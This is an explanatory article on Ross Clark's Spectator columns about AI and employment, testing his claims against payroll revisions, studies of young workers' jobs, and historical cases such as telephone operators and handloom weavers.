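# Ross Clark's Spectator columns on AI, jobs, productivity and the economy

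## Who Ross Clark is and which forecasts the columns answer

Ross Clark is a British journalist who writes leaders (unsigned editorials) and signed columns for The Spectator, a conservative weekly based in London. He has written for the magazine for three decades and also writes Ross on Why?, a Substack newsletter. A few of his columns, the first apparently from 2014, are about artificial intelligence (AI) and the economy. Most of these argue either that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment or that British government plans for AI will not revive the country's growth.

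Clark writes mostly about tax, welfare, housing, party politics and climate policy, with AI as a sideline. The magazine's Australian site lists 25 pieces under his name between 10 September and 13 November 2026, and two of the titles mention AI or concern job cuts linked to it. His books include *Not Zero*, *The Road to Southend Pier* and *Far From EUtopia*, and his latest, *Britain is Bust*, is about a coming sovereign debt crisis. *Not Zero* attacks Britain's legal target of cutting its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. "No-one has spent more time opposing Britain's net zero target than me," Clark wrote in 2026. Some of his AI columns depend on the price of electricity, a subject on which he had firm views long before ChatGPT.

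### The columns on AI

The pieces below are listed by date. Two are marked as unconfirmed because nothing confirms that Clark wrote them.

- June 2014, apparently. In *Will Artificial Intelligence put my job at risk?* Clark expects technology to eliminate white-collar jobs over the next century as it eliminated blue-collar ones over the past two.
- May 2023. In *BT replacing jobs with AI is nothing to be scared of* Clark answers the telecoms company's plan to hand 10,000 jobs to AI: no technology so far has stopped employment from reaching new highs.
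- June 2023. In *Is AI all it's cracked up to be?* Clark questions the hope of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI would be a new engine of British growth.
- January 2025, authorship unconfirmed. The writer of The Spectator's *AI won't save Britain with one quick trick* (2025) attacks the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's plan to expand AI computing and its use in public services, and would prefer low taxes, simple regulation and affordable energy.
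- October 2025. In The Spectator's *Has the AI jobs bloodbath finally arrived?* Clark argues that job cuts at Amazon and UPS do not show up in total US employment.
- 5 February 2026. In The Spectator's *The glaring flaw in Keir Starmer's AI plan* (2026) Clark asks how Britain will power an industry that now consumes energy as voraciously as steel or shipbuilding.
- 16 February 2026, authorship unconfirmed. The writer of The Spectator's *Don't blame AI for this jobs bloodbath* (2026) blames employment law and higher payroll taxes, and not AI, for the fall in British payrolls.
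- 19 October 2026. In "AI is blowing apart the case for net zero", Clark takes up the old promise that "green jobs" would transform the British economy.
- 23 October 2026. In "Who cares if Barclays lays off 5 per cent of its staff?", written the day after the bank announced its cuts, Clark begins by asking readers to imagine a City of London full of largely unmanned office blocks.

The year of the first post, 2014, is inferred from two details in it. Clark advertises a Spectator debate on "Wednesday 18 June" and jokes about a salesman calling on "Mr Nelson". Fraser Nelson edited the magazine from 2009 to 2024, and 2014 was the only year in that period when 18 June fell on a Wednesday.

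Dates and bylines are a problem for the later pieces too, because The Spectator has British, American and Australian editions that reprint one another's work. The American site labels pieces from London "From our UK edition". Clark's page there shows no such label on his October 2025 column, *Has the AI jobs bloodbath finally arrived?*, and the column uses American spelling ("labor", "de-emphasized"), so he seems to have written it for American readers. The Australian reprint is dated 3.50 a.m. on 30 October and credits The Spectator World, the American edition. If that is Sydney time, it was still the afternoon of 29 October in London. On the same assumption, the January 2025 piece, dated 14 January in Australia, appeared on the afternoon of 13 January in Britain, the day the government launched its plan.

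Clark wrote the October 2025 column. Neither the American text nor the Australian reprint has a byline, but the column's headline and opening paragraph appear on his page on the American site. He almost certainly wrote the piece of 5 February 2026 too. That week's leading article, The Spectator's *How to fight the AI revolution* (2026), credits him with the argument that exorbitant energy prices will keep Britain from competing in AI computing, and the piece is about that problem.

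No such confirmation exists for the January 2025 piece. Its resemblance to Clark's columns is weak evidence that he wrote it, because several people at the magazine write in a similar way. The writer mocks the idea that AI will mend potholes, and Clark makes the same joke about Keir Starmer, then prime minister, a year later. The complaint about energy prices is also familiar. In *Politicians, not ChatGPT, caused the recruitment slump*, Lynn blames politicians rather than AI for a fall in entry-level jobs, which is very close to the thesis of the piece of 16 February 2026. Clark had also written against the rise in National Insurance, the payroll tax in question, so Lynn, Clark or someone else could have written that piece. Both pieces are best treated as The Spectator's and not as evidence of what Clark thinks.

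The magazine also has no single position on the subject that would settle the matter. The leading article that credits Clark also warns of a "white-collar wipeout" in law and accountancy on the scale of late 20th-century deindustrialisation. Clark has been much calmer in his signed columns since 2023.

### Displacement, net job destruction and productivity

Much of the dispute over AI and work comes from confusing displacement with net job destruction. Displacement is the loss of people's work to machines. Net job destruction is a fall in total employment, after counting new jobs against lost ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 jobs and software takes over 50 of them. Displacement is 50. If employers elsewhere create 70 jobs in the same period, total employment rises to 1,020 and there is no net destruction, although the 50 people who lost their work may not get the new jobs. If employers create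 only 20, total employment falls to 970 and net destruction is 30.

Clark readily accepts that AI will displace workers. In the BT column he expects it to take "many jobs", and in October 2025 he warns all but the best programmers that their jobs are at risk. But he doubts that AI will cause a mass net loss of jobs, and writes that it would be the first technology in history to do so.

Clark thinks the pessimists commit what economists call the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. MoneyWeek's *Will AI really wipe out all our jobs?* illustrates the mistake with shoes. If a machine makes shoes more cheaply, more people can buy them, and buyers have money left over for other things, which somebody has to produce. This is a good reason to think that work will not run out, but it does not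 establish how soon the new jobs will come, where they will be or what they will pay.

Labour productivity is economic output per hour worked or per worker, and job cuts can raise it. Cameron (2026), in *AI is coming for bankers*, reports that Barclays is cutting 5,000 jobs, about 5 per cent of its workforce, as it expands its use of AI. About 60 per cent of the cuts are in support functions, including software developers, and 1,000 of the jobs have already gone. If Barclays did the same amount of business with 95 per cent of the staff, output per worker would rise by a little over 5 per cent.

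As with a single bank, productivity across an economy would climb if AI were replacing workers on a large scale while output held up. MoneyWeek cites a similar test from The Economist, in which the signs of a real jobs apocalypse would be sharply rising productivity, weak growth in real wages, and growth in US output per person above 2.5 per cent a year, the historical ceiling for the most advanced economies. Jobs and growth are therefore harder to separate than they appear in Clark's columns. If AI were destroying many jobs, it should also be raising productivity and growth, so large job losses from AI are unlikely without those gains.

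### The forecasts in the background

Three predictions did much to shape the debate Clark joined. They differ in what they predict and in whether anyone could check them.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of total US employment was at high risk of automation. Pethokoukis (2024) describes their method in *The AI Revolution*. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable (1) or not (0), using their own judgement. They then trained a program on these labels and on the job traits that make automation harder, and used it to calculate a probability for each of about 700 occupations. Jobs in transport, logistics, office support and production were rated high risk, as were many service jobs. The probability tended to be higher for occupations with low pay and little schooling.

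The 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations that computers could take over, in the paper's words, "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Read literally, that period ends somewhere between 2023 and 2033. Frey and Osborne did not predict that 47 per cent of Americans would be out of work, and their method made no allowance for new jobs. They have since updated the analysis in *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal* to cover generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, code or video on request. A later Goldman Sachs analysis, which Pethokoukis also reports, shows how much the estimate depends on the method. The bank's economists looked at the separate tasks within each job and concluded that AI could substitute for 7 per cent of US employment and complement 63 per cent, leaving 30 per cent unaffected.

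Elon Musk's prediction is far broader and vaguer. Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*, reports that Musk told Sunak in London on 2 November 2023 that "there will come a point where no job is needed". Musk said people could still work for personal satisfaction, but AI would be able to do everything, and everyone would receive a "universal high income". He thought this would probably be good. The conversation followed the AI safety summit, whose announcement Clark had greeted coolly in June. Musk gave no date for the end of necessary work, so employment figures cannot refute his prediction. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025 and would probably exceed all humans within five years. Those dates apply to AI's abilities, not to employment. He does not appear to have retracted the remark about work, and in February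 2026 The Spectator's leading article still linked him with the abolition of work.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the forecast that is easiest to test. In May 2025 he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Unlike Frey and Osborne's estimate, this is a claim about net job losses, because unemployment would reach that level only if new jobs failed to make up for the lost ones. MoneyWeek puts the current unemployment rate across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at 5 per cent. Amodei's period runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so the forecast has not yet failed.

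Amodei's January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which The Spectator's leader writers discussed a few weeks later, still warned of job losses at unprecedented speed. Olson (2026), a technology columnist at Bloomberg, has since written that "the tech CEOs may have stopped predicting the death of jobs". That remark is hedged and concerns the industry's bosses as a group, so it doesn't show that Amodei has changed his mind.

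Clark names none of these forecasters in the 2014 post, the BT column or the October 2025 column, his longest discussions of jobs. The forecasts are context for his argument rather than its declared target. He usually writes in response to the news, which in the last week of October 2025 was Amazon's decision to cut 14,000 white-collar jobs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) treated the same decision, along with hiring slowdowns at JPMorgan and Walmart, as grounds for "acute concern" about a job apocalypse among office workers. Clark set out to calm that concern. He comes closest to naming an opponent when he refers to the "received wisdom" that AI is the industrial revolution of the white-collar classes. His own headline writers seem to have shared some of that view. The line beneath the title on the American site describes Amazon and UPS as replacing 14,000 jobs each with AI, whereas Clark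 writes only that they cut them.

Clark argues against a mood, which makes his position harder to test than Amodei's. Amodei gave a number and a deadline, so by the middle of 2030 anyone will be able to look up whether he was right. Clark never says how large a fall in employment, or over how many years, would persuade him that this technology is different from earlier ones.

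## What employment figures show about AI and jobs

Clark makes his most detailed statistical argument in his October 2025 Spectator column about Amazon and UPS each cutting 14,000 jobs. He pointed out that Amazon is not the whole economy and turned to US payroll employment, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly estimate of the number of jobs on employers' payrolls. It had risen by 22,000 in August and by 1.466 million over 12 months, which he called "a remarkably dry bloodbath".

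He then went through the figures by industry. Professional and business services, where he might have expected AI to do the most harm, had lost 55,000 jobs over the year. Manufacturing had lost 78,000, the biggest fall, which he used mainly to mock Donald Trump's tariffs. Private education and health services had gained 862,000, although people had predicted mass losses to AI there too. His one exception was coding, where he had read of large job losses to the technology coders themselves had built, but he gave no figure.

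Education and health supplied about 59 per cent of the net gain, leaving about 604,000 jobs for everything else. Clark took this growth as a sign that Americans were not yet using AI to teach their children or examine their knees. His point about health care is fair, but the growth is weak evidence about teaching, because most American schoolteachers work for state and local government, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts separately, and private education has hardly grown. The bureau's *Summary table B. Establishment data, seasonally adjusted* shows that the combined category gained 697,000 jobs in 2025, of which health care and social assistance account for about 693,000.

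### How the figures changed

The monthly payroll figure is an estimate from a survey of employers. A change of less than about 122,000 is not statistically significant, so the August gain of 22,000 was indistinguishable from zero. Once a year, in a benchmark revision, the bureau corrects the survey against tax records that cover about 97 per cent of payroll jobs.

On 9 September 2025, seven weeks before Clark's column, the bureau announced in its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark* (2025) that it had probably overstated employment in March 2025 by 911,000 jobs, or 0.6 per cent. The average error over the previous ten years was 0.2 per cent. The bureau does not change its official series until the following February, so Clark quoted the official numbers correctly. But he didn't mention the warning, which bore directly on his argument. Private education and health accounted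 for only 35,000 jobs of the estimated overcount. The other 876,000 were elsewhere in the economy, including 158,000 in professional and business services.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the error builds up steadily from one March to the next, according to its *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025). Seven of those 12 months fall within Clark's period, so subtracting about 530,000 of the 911,000 jobs from his 1.466 million leaves roughly 935,000. Outside education and health, the gain shrinks from 604,000 to roughly 90,000. The figures needed for this rough calculation were publicly available in October 2025.

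The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the final revision in February, in *The Employment Situation* (2026). It was about as large, at 898,000 jobs. The bureau also revised August 2025 from a gain of 22,000 jobs to a loss of 70,000, partly because of late survey returns. On the same assumption about the error, Clark's 12-month gain comes to about 770,000, a little over half of what he reported. For 2025 as a whole, the bureau cut its estimate of job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, or about 15,000 a month.

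| | Clark's figures, 12 months to August 2025 | Revised figures, calendar year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All payroll jobs | +1,466,000 | +181,000 |
| Private education and health | +862,000 | +697,000 |
| Everything else | +604,000 | −516,000 |
| Professional and business services | −55,000 | −126,000 |
| Manufacturing | −78,000 | −108,000 |

The periods covered by the two columns overlap by only eight months, so revisions do not explain the whole difference between them. Still, the revised figures fit Clark's argument much less well. Outside education and health, American employers shed about half a million jobs in 2025.

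Little of that loss points clearly to AI, however. Government accounts for 186,000 of it, in a year when many federal employees took an offer of deferred resignation. Transport and warehousing lost about 104,000. Even in professional and business services, about 71,000 of the 126,000 lost jobs were at temporary help agencies, not law or accounting firms. The revision weakens Clark's evidence that the job market was healthy, but it is not evidence that AI was harming it.

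The next correction looks much smaller. AskFuzz, a news aggregator, reports a preliminary revision of −79,000 for March 2026.

### Amazon and UPS

Amazon announced its cuts on 28 October, two months after the period Clark's figures cover, so his totals could not have included them. The cuts would not have been visible even if they had come earlier, because the two companies' combined 28,000 jobs are less than 0.02 per cent of US payroll employment, far below what the monthly survey can detect.

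The UPS figure also included older job cuts. OODA Loop's *Tens of Thousands of White-Collar Jobs Are Disappearing* reports that UPS said it had reduced its management workforce by about 14,000 positions over the previous 22 months, an average of about 640 a month since the start of 2024 rather than a single round of redundancies. *Big companies (Amazon, UPS, Target) cutting thousands of workers!* notes that the company reported separate cuts to its "operational workforce" in the same quarterly results.

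AI's role in the cuts is harder to determine. Axios reported that Amazon had cited AI, but a company can do that without meaning that software now does the dismissed workers' jobs. *Amazon is pushing out thousands of workers into a job market* (Chapman, 2025) describes a firm that was spending more on AI while cutting costs elsewhere. Fortune (2025) likewise connects the "big bets" in Amazon's announcement with the tens of billions of dollars the company spends each year on data centres and other infrastructure. On that account, some office workers lost their jobs to help pay for AI, not because it had replaced them. Fortune called it "likely an oversimplification" to attribute the cuts at Amazon, UPS, Microsoft and IBM mostly to AI replacing workers.

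The same doubt applies to wider counts of layoffs. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) reports more than 150,000 US layoffs in October 2025, the most for any October in over two decades, with about 50,000 attributed to AI. The AI figure depends on the reasons employers choose to give, and AI may be a more flattering explanation than weak sales or overhiring.

### What a total can hide

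Suppose five of a firm's 100 staff leave each year, and it normally hires five graduates to replace them. With AI, it needs to hire only two. The firm dismisses nobody, but three graduates miss out on jobs they would have had there. If a hospital hires three extra nurses that year, total employment is the same as it would have been, but the three graduates can't take those jobs unless they are qualified nurses.

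Clark's breakdown by industry only partly solves this problem, because each industry employs people in many occupations. An accountant who works for a hospital counts as a health worker in the payroll figures. The monthly industry figures also do not separate workers by age, and they show the net change in jobs but not how many people employers hired.

Total employment figures also can't show what would have happened without AI. Payrolls might have grown faster over the 12 months Clark discusses, or more slowly, since AI also creates work. To get closer to an answer, researchers have to compare workers or firms that AI affects a lot with similar ones that it affects less.

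### Studies of workers

The best-known research of this kind comes from Stanford University and first appeared in August 2025, two months before Clark's column. The latest version, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for one in six American workers. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could affect, then compares employment in the more and less exposed ones since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

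Like Clark, they see no widespread job displacement across the economy. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15 per cent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

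Most of the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from people leaving or losing jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where they use it more for assistance. The shortfall remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so if AI is the cause, Clark's exception for coders was too narrow.

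It remains uncertain whether AI is the cause, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Their estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring are in the same direction but have become more sensitive to the choice of method. But the gap kept widening well after interest rates had peaked, so high borrowing costs alone are a poor explanation.

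Other American research is mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites work by Johnston and Makridis that links AI to rising employment across whole sectors. It also cites Tucker, who found in government records that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell just after ChatGPT appeared, though after adjustment some of that trend may have started earlier. The Yale Budget Lab, which tracks how quickly the mix of US occupations is changing, had found no discernible disruption by October 2025. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reported that employment in AI-exposed occupations fell in June 2026.

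A Danish study is the strongest evidence on Clark's side. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces and matched their answers to official records of hours and earnings. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* reports that adopting AI had no effect on either, and that this estimate was precise. Danish workers had taken up AI early, so slow adoption does not explain the result. But a study of people with jobs may miss those whom employers never hired, and the Stanford researchers find the harm in that group.

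### Studies of firms

In March 2026 the European Central Bank published a study of 5,000 eurozone firms. Firms that adopted AI were 4 per cent more likely to hire, according to The Spectator Australia's *The surprising truth about AI and jobs* (2026). This is encouraging, but it does not establish that AI increases employment overall. Growing firms may be more willing to buy new technology, in which case growth explains both the adoption of AI and the hiring. A firm that uses AI well may also take business from rivals, which then employ fewer people.

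By contrast, McPhail's *Is AI really taking young people's jobs?* cites a British Chambers of Commerce finding of net job losses of 8 per cent at firms that had used AI for more than a year. The same caution applies, since struggling firms may turn to AI to save money.

Most of this evidence is compatible with a small effect on total employment and a larger one on people starting out. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), also supports this reading and suggests that AI may be partly responsible for the tough market facing new graduates. Clark was probably right in October 2025 that there was no general bloodbath, but his figures could not have detected a problem limited to people starting out.

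Economists who see little effect so far do not expect that to last either. Humlum and Brynjolfsson disagree about how much AI is affecting jobs now, but OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that both signed an open letter in July warning of potentially widespread displacement.

### Unemployment in late 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4 per cent in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the same as in January 2025. Britain's was 4.6 per cent in the three months to September. Both rates are less than half of 10 per cent, the bottom of the range Amodei predicted. In an American labour force of roughly 170 million, a rise from 4 to 10 per cent would put about 10 million more people out of work. Lichtenberg writes in *The most reassuring argument about AI and jobs* (2026) that Amodei has since walked the prediction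 back.

The low American unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a rise of 86,000, and unemployment fell partly because the labour force shrank by 178,000. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Dean Baker, an economist quoted by Xinhua, thinks recent job growth of 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration is close to zero. If that is right, weak job creation and low unemployment can both continue for some time, and neither is strong evidence about AI's effect on jobs.

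The British figures are even less certain. EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) reports that employment rose by an estimated 155,000 while vacancies fell to 690,000. It also reports a warning from the Office for National Statistics that changes to its survey make short-term movements less certain. Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, puts the number of young people not in education, employment or training at around a million, the highest level since 2013.

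### The dispute over young people's jobs in Britain

The Intergenerational Foundation's *AI is eating young people* (2026) blames AI for closing off first jobs, and warns that a late start means lower lifetime earnings and less chance of buying a home. The Spectator published the opposing case in August, in a piece by Sam McPhail, not Ross Clark. McPhail's byline is on the British site, but the Australian reprint of 28 August has no byline, so the piece is easily mistaken for one of Clark's.

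McPhail accepts that AI is taking some young people's jobs but puts much of the blame on the government for making them expensive to employ. Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, raised employers' National Insurance by £25 billion. Since 2019 the minimum wage has risen in real terms by 39 per cent for under-18s and by 33 per cent for those aged 18 to 20. For workers aged 21 and over it has risen by 56 per cent, partly because the government lowered the age at which the full rate applies. New employment law has made it riskier to take on beginners.

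This argument is persuasive for shops, pubs and hotels. Retail and hospitality employ many young people at or near the minimum wage, and McPhail reports that they have shed 226,000 jobs since 2023. Vigar's briefing puts the loss over the past year at 140,000. Generative AI can do few of those jobs.

Labour costs are a weaker explanation for the fall in graduate jobs. The minimum wage matters less there, because graduate employers mostly pay above it. The timing also fits poorly. Adzuna, a job search site, counted 8,383 graduate vacancies in June 2026, down 46 per cent in a year and 84 per cent from the peak in 2017. Those percentages imply about 52,000 vacancies at the peak and 15,500 in June 2025, so more than four-fifths of the fall had happened by then, two months after the National Insurance rise took effect. Much of it may also have come before ChatGPT, which would weaken the case for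 blaming AI too.

The official estimate of the tax's effect is also modest. McPhail cites an estimate by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, that the change to the tax threshold could reduce employment by the equivalent of 50,000 full-time jobs. McPhail also reports that Britain lost almost 100,000 jobs in the year to July 2026. The two figures use different units, but the gap between them suggests that other causes could account for much of the loss.

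Foreign evidence also suggests that British policy is only part of the explanation. Reeves's budget does not explain the shortfall among young Americans in AI-exposed jobs, and Deloitte's *Is AI driving unemployment?* notes that unemployment has risen across much of the industrial world since ChatGPT's launch. Higher interest rates, rather than AI, could account for some of that rise.

Separating the effect of AI on jobs from that of labour costs would require comparing British employers that faced the same rise in costs but used AI differently. McPhail makes no such comparison. The closest evidence in the piece is a Lancaster University survey of 1,000 business leaders, in which two in five employers said investing in AI had reduced their entry-level roles. The survey did not establish by how much, or whether they would have cut those roles anyway to save on tax and wages.

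## Whether earlier machines are a guide to AI

Clark's October 2025 column is mostly about employment figures, but Clark bases its conclusion on history. Every labour-saving technology, "from ploughs, to power looms to robotics", Clark writes, has prompted claims similar to those now made about AI and jobs. Each destroyed jobs, but for every job lost it led to "more than one new job in some other industry", and society grew richer because workers were free to do other things. Clark sees no reason why AI should be the first exception.

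Total employment grew as machines spread. Clark explains this by arguing that machines free workers and raise incomes, and that the extra spending creates jobs elsewhere. He predicts that AI will do the same. He could be right about the past and still wrong about AI if AI differs from earlier machines in whatever made the new jobs possible.

### The lump of labour fallacy

Clark's argument in the column is a standard reply to the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that there is only so much work to go round, though he does not mention the fallacy. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2022) find a similar mistake in economic research. Much of it treats the list of tasks people do as fixed, which implies that automation pushes workers into an ever narrower range of activities.

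Pointing out the fallacy refutes one argument that AI will cause mass unemployment, but it does not prove that people, rather than machines, will do the new work.

### New kinds of work

The broad record supports Clark. Susskind (2025) notes in *Automation Anxiety*, a Gresham College lecture, that British unemployment has risen and fallen since 1760 but technology has never caused lasting mass unemployment.

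The content of work has also changed a great deal. Autor and colleagues traced new kinds of work through the indexes that US Census staff use to classify the jobs people report. The indexes list about 30,000 job titles, and staff add one when enough people report an activity that used to be rare or unknown. "Technician, fingernail" entered in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. Most Americans now work in specialities that entered the indexes after 1940. Apollo's *60% of today’s workers are employed in occupations that didn’t exist* (2024) is a chart based on the same research.

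That title overstates the finding, because the 60 per cent is not a count of jobs that machines created. Autor and colleagues explain that new work is usually a speciality within an old trade, such as solar electrician, or a niche that has grown.

The same research complicates Clark's claim that the machines which destroy jobs also create them. Autor and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. They distinguished automation (inventions that do workers' tasks) from augmentation (inventions that improve or extend what an occupation produces). New job titles tended to appear where there was more augmentation. Automation did not predict new titles, and employment shrank in the occupations exposed to it. This suggests that new work depends partly on a different sort of invention from automation, though it doesn't refute Clark, who expects the new jobs to appear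 in other industries. Automation also appears to have reduced demand for labour more strongly since about 1980 than before, while augmentation does not appear to have become better at raising it.

### The telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next 20 years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced most of them with mechanical switches and dial telephones in over half of the US network. It did this one city at a time, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare cities before and after the change with similar cities that kept their operators.

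The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city switched. These jobs had made up about 2 per cent of employment among young white American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired. Yet the next young women were about as likely to work as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, and more took lower-paid jobs in food service.

Clark's history accounts for the next generation of workers but not for the women who were already operators, who did worse. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than they would have been without the switch. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, the switch made a move to a lower-paid occupation about 10 percentage points more likely.

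The usual explanation of where new jobs come from fits this case badly. In Deloitte's version, technology raises productivity and demand, which creates jobs elsewhere. But telephone charges typically rose after the switch, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers instead found new uses for young women who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed such workers before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to write up patients' notes.

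This adjustment was not automatic. In the cities the Great Depression hit hardest, employment among young women did fall after the switch. Automation that arrives in a slump may do lasting damage that the same machines would not do in a boom.

### The handloom weavers

Clark's own example, the power loom, is a harder case for him. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how two machines in the same industry had very different effects on workers.

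Spinning machines came first, and over the 18th century they cut the labour needed to turn 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn from more than 50,000 hours to about 300. Some spinners lost their work, but the cheap yarn created more work for weavers, who still worked by hand. Their number rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806, and for a time they earned good money. This is the process Clark describes. Many economists of the day concluded from it that new machinery would be equally painless everywhere.

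The power loom proved them wrong. Handloom weavers' average weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence (£1) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Allowing for prices, they had lost more than half their pay by 1820. But the number of weavers did not fall. There were about 240,000 in 1820 and between 200,000 and 250,000 in the early 1830s, partly because there was little other work in Lancashire and partly because many hated factory discipline. A count of weavers in 1820 would therefore have shown none of the harm the power loom had done.

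The power loom probably doesn't explain the whole fall in hand-loom weavers' pay. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and they spread much faster after that. Hand weaving was also easy to learn, so newcomers may have held down pay. *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (Allen, 2018) argues that the weavers' earlier prosperity was part of the cause, because high earnings made it more profitable to develop a machine that saved their labour.

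Recovery took decades. Acemoglu and Johnson think real wages across the British economy did not clearly rise until the 1830s, although historians who use a different price index are more optimistic. *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living* dates the first improvement for cotton workers as a whole, including handloom weavers, to the 1840s, by which time a weaver aged 25 in 1806 would have been about 60.

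There was no mass unemployment in these years, so Clark's claim about total employment holds. His claim that the machines enriched society is true only over a period longer than many weavers' working lives. Susskind similarly argues that the Luddites, the workers who smashed machines, were wrong to fear lasting mass unemployment but right that machines would damage the pay, quality and status of their work.

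### Counting the new jobs

Nobody has the figures to calculate whether ploughs, power looms or robots created "more than one new job" for each job lost. Suppose a country has 1,000 jobs, machines destroy 100 of them, and 20 years later there are 1,200. Employers must have created 300 jobs, or three for each one lost. But if the population also grew by a fifth, many of those jobs might have appeared without any machines. To calculate Clark's ratio, a historian would have to know how many of the 300 existed because of the machines.

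Feigenbaum and Gross can compare cities, so they come closer than most to showing whether new jobs replaced the lost ones, but even their figures do not settle the question. The switch to dialling removed operator jobs equal in number to 0.66 per cent of all young white American-born women. The share of these women in work rose by 0.03 percentage points, which would mean slightly more than one new job for each one lost. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so the result is compatible with anything from no replacement at all to more than two new jobs for each one lost. Clark's claim would have been better supported if he had said only that employment kept growing.

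### Displacement and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a better way to think about the question than a fixed ratio. In their account, as Acemoglu and Johnson summarise it, automation displaces workers from some tasks but also lowers costs, which can raise demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks that need people help workers most. The net effect can help or hurt workers.

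Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, with ten people working on each. Machines take over 20 tasks and displace 200 workers. Lower costs then raise employment in each of the remaining 80 tasks from ten people to 11, which adds 80 jobs. If employers also create 15 new tasks with ten workers each, that adds another 150. The 230 new jobs outnumber the 200 lost, as Clark would expect, and total employment rises from 1,000 to 1,030. With only five new tasks, it would fall to 930.

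The shortfall might appear in wages instead of unemployment, as it did for the weavers. Automation raises average output per worker, but it can still reduce what one more worker is worth to an employer. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks became widespread in Britain only after about 1850, which would help explain why workers waited so long for better pay.

Robots are the most recent of Clark's examples and the most disputed. Acemoglu and Johnson cite evidence that robots and other digital technologies have reduced the employment and real earnings of workers who used to do the same tasks. Feigenbaum and Gross note that studies of automation disagree about its net effect on employment.

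### If AI can do the new jobs too

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he had changed his mind. He wrote in a letter that "there would be no demand for labour" if machinery could do all the work that people do.

Kevin Drum applies the same thought to AI in *Please God, no more about the Luddites*, on his blog Jabberwocking. Earlier machines mostly replaced muscle, and people were still needed for their brains. An AI that could do anything a human brain can do could also do any new jobs it created, and do them better and more cheaply. Drum adds that there has been only one industrial revolution, which is little basis for predicting the next.

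This is the most serious objection to Clark's prediction, and invoking the lump of labour fallacy does not answer it. Drum can accept that the amount of work will keep growing, because he denies only that people will do it. In the example above, employers might create 15 new tasks and immediately give ten of them to AI, leaving five for people and total employment at 930 again. But Drum's conclusion depends on an AI that matches all human abilities, and it cannot be used to estimate how many jobs will go before then.

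One reply is based on comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave work to people even when a machine is better at it. Suppose an AI system can draft 20 contracts or answer 40 letters in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer ten letters. If the AI spends an hour on letters, 20 fewer contracts get drafted. If four people answer those letters instead, only four fewer contracts get drafted. As long as AI time is scarce, it is better to use it for contracts and leave the letters to people.

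The weakness of this reply is that the person's work could pay too little to live on if AI becomes cheap and plentiful. Four hours of a person's work on letters are worth no more than one hour of the AI's, so no employer would pay the person more an hour than a quarter of what an hour of AI costs. One of Drum's readers argues that people will keep many jobs because they do them well enough and cost less than a machine. That may be true of cleaning, where a capable robot would be expensive, but the argument is less reassuring for work that needs only a computer.

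Other readers point to services that customers want a human to provide, such as care, teaching and live performance. This demand could last even if machines became better at the work, so it is a stronger reply to Drum than comparative advantage. But nobody knows how many jobs it could support or at what wage. Autor and colleagues find that personal services have been an important source of new work for Americans without degrees since 1980, but much of it is poorly paid.

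### Tasks and jobs

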